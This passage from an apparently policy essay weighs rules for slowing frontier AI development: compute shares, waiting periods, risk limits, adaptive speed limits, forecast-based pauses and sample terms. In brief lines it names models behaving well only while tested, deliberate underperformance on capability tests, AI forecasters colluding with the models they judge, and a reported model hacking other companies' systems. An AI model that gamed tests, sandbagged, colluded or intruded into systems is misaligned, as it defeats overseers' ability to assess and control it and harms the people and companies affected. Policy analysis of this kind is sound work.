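A less drastic rule sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Inspectors would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects involve both. Companies would therefore have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but it would be paying for research that its competitors got for free.

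Of the four rules, only minimum shares guarantee resources for safety. But if companies have to publish everything, they may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which makes the results less useful. A company could also get around the rule by having a "customer" generate training data and sell it back, so the project would ban such purchases. Leicht considers limits on resources fairly easy to game. Most of the extra time would also come while models were still relatively weak, when the project thinks extra time is worth least.

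Another rule would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next one. The effect would be small if AI barely speeds up research and would grow with the speedup, so people who doubt that progress will accelerate sharply would have less reason to object. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and people would have months to find out whether it could be trusted to work on its successor. However, inspectors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies could abuse any exemption for safety work.

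Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a shorter waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. A pause can be much longer than the delay it causes. For example, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days of delay.

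The last rule limits the risk itself, and the project's August post calls it the best guess at an ideal system. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming months. The government would forbid the company to exceed a set level of risk. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even if those were less efficient.

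The project's example uses the estimates that Gan borrowed of 18 months of progress at full speed and a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. The project guesses that a risk limit could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it says, this means a risk of about 1 percent per company per month.

That figure is right only if the process still takes 18 months. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, but about 60 percent if the limit stretched the process to 30 months. To keep the total at 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to average a little under 0.6 percent a month. A limit on monthly risk therefore has to get stricter as the delay gets longer.

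Even the lower figure is high by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly limit, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

The rule would depend on uncertain judgments, as do the project's estimates of 75 and 40 percent. Companies would press the assessors to report low risks. A government could punish a company it disliked by pressuring the assessors, and nobody could prove that their numbers were biased. A general limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every company equally. The rule also rewards companies for keeping risk low now, and may not reward research whose benefits come years later. By December the project had decided that the rule was not the right way to pace AI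 for the time being, and preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development.

### What could end the delay

An exit condition is a stated finding or date that ends a delay. The simplest is a fixed date. Everyone can tell when it has arrived, but it may arrive before the technology is any safer. A date puts the burden of proof on people who want the delay to continue. That burden can be light, as Congress has shown by renewing its clause on germline editing for about a decade.

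A safety test puts the burden of proof on people who want to restart development. MIRI's draft would halt dangerous development "until AI development can proceed without these risks." No powerful technology could meet that condition if it were taken literally. A more specific test might be passable, but a model that can detect the test could pass by behaving well only while being tested.

Ending a delay at a risk threshold means accepting that some danger will remain. Bostrom's formula and Binder's rule both imply this exit condition, since under either one people should launch once the risk has fallen far enough. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and both supporters and opponents of restarting will try to influence the estimate.

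Fist and colleagues propose an if-then version of pacing, which restricts only certain activities. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to be severely dangerous, and at what point. If companies crossed that threshold, it would give them incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or helping society withstand the effects of new ones.

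The rule could appeal both to people who expect automated research to fizzle out, since they would expect it never to apply, and to people who expect an explosion and so think it would take effect. Companies might make models deliberately underperform on the tests that measure automation, though the AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this. A bigger problem is that the rule specifies what starts the restrictions but not what ends them. Presumably they would end when research had made further automation safe enough, but the law would need to specify how to judge this.

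### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A delay can end over time rather than on a single day. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that lets a technology advance gradually as evidence comes in.

In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Evidence arrives both as time passes (learning by waiting) and as the technology grows (learning by doing). The company may know more than the regulator, and it is keener to go ahead than society should be because it gets an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm.

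The regulator could tax the company in any way it liked. An adaptive speed limit is the following simple tax:

tax = 0 if the technology is at or below the cap, and infinite if it is above the cap

The regulator sets the cap by working out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows at the time. The cap rises when the evidence is good and stays the same when it is bad.

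Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however keen it is. To see why, suppose the next step would be worth +10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad. Society should take the step if the technology is more than 50 percent likely to be good. A company that bears only half the harm would take it above 33 percent. If the company still stops below the cap, it has either seen bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Stopping then benefits society too, so the regulator only has to prevent the company from going too fast.

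They also prove that, if the technology can have only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. This supports the premise that the delay will end. Officials who promise to lift a halt in five years may prefer to break that promise when the time comes. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator raises the cap because it wants to at the time.

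The result also holds if researchers can make a bad technology good over time, as safety researchers hope to do with AI. The assumption that nobody can scale back fits Peter Barnett's point that a model is hard to delete.

But the model has only one company and no rival country, so it can't show how high the cap should be when China might catch up. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't suggest a cap for AI, and they leave the question of who should decide to democratic debate. Looking back, they think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger AI models had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked into other companies' systems.

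### Using forecasts to start and stop

A regulator needs some measure of danger to know when to raise the cap. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck suggests using AI to provide one. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters that could read the code, research notes and training records of every leading company. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a company went ahead with its plans.

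If the chance rose above a threshold, the company would have to pause. It could resume once the same measure, the forecast risk of resuming, had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the public before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that a biological incident anywhere in the world will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

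Forecasters would first have to show that they can accurately predict more frequent events, such as model release dates, scores on future tests and minor security failures. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than the best human forecasters, so he would use both AI and human forecasters. AI forecasters might also collude with the models they were supposed to judge. He would reduce this risk by using AI forecasters from different developers and not telling the companies which ones he had chosen.

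A good record on common events doesn't prove that someone can forecast catastrophes, though. If a forecast leads to a pause, nobody finds out whether it was right. Abaluck acknowledges that a high forecast shows that something should be done, but not what. To choose between a pause and stricter safeguards, a regulator would need to know how much each would lower the risk.

He leaves the threshold open but says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would clearly require immediate action. The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month would allow each company a risk of about 11 percent a year, and three companies together about 30 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI takeover might not kill everyone, but it shows how much an exit condition depends on the number chosen. The AI Futures Project suggests setting that number at the level of risk the United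 States could achieve by acting alone. This level is based on what is feasible, and people could still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

### A sample set of terms

The table sets out terms for a one-year slowdown by the United States, with one clause for each premise in the argument for delay. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The terms and numbers are only examples.

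| Premise | Clause that supports it |
|---|---|
| Danger | The limits start when two of three independent auditors find that a company's AI can do nearly all of its software engineering, or when a company refuses to admit the auditors. |
| Future capability | Each company spends 25 percent of its computing power on published safety research. Every three months, a safety team tries to find faults that testers have hidden in a model. |
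| Compliance | The government offers China the same terms. The limits loosen if intelligence agencies judge that a Chinese company is within two months of the leading American one. |
| An end to the delay | The limits expire after 12 months. Congress may extend them once, for six months, if the forecast risk of going ahead hasn't fallen by half. |
| Cost | Companies keep selling their existing models and use at least 70 percent of their computing power to run them. Medical AI that can't do AI research is exempt. |
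| Risk while waiting | Companies check the identity of anyone who uses AI for high-risk biology. After the delay, the share of computing power for new models rises from 5 percent in steps over a year, to prevent a sudden jump. |
| Alternatives | If two tests in a row show no improvement in safety, the government has to publish a comparison with other options, such as stricter precautions at full speed. |
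| Principle | The law counts people alive today, and requires a year's wait to remove at least one percentage point of the risk of extinction. |

The one-point requirement is slightly above the 0.8 points that would justify a year's delay if AI could prevent every death. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the same delay for far less than 0.8 points.

The clause on compliance can override the one on future capability, because the limits loosen if China catches up, even if AI is no safer. Only an agreement that rivals can verify would remove this conflict.

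### A checklist for both sides

No terms for a delay will satisfy everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a year far too short, and Jensen Huang wants no slowdown. But many people on both sides object to particular features of a delay, and a proposal could address their objections.

A defender could accept a limited delay if:

- it starts before AI can automate most AI research, and companies can't avoid the trigger by postponing a test
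- outsiders can check that companies are slowing down and that safety research is getting the promised resources
- governments use the time to seek an agreement with rivals
- the restart is gradual, and the limits return if serious new dangers appear

A critic could accept one if:

- people can keep using existing AI, especially for medical research
- safety researchers can still study the strongest models that exist
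- supporters say in advance what result would show that the delay had failed
- the limits apply equally to every leading company, so officials can't use them to punish one
- the limits loosen if a rival is about to take the lead
- the delay expires unless its supporters can show good reason to extend it
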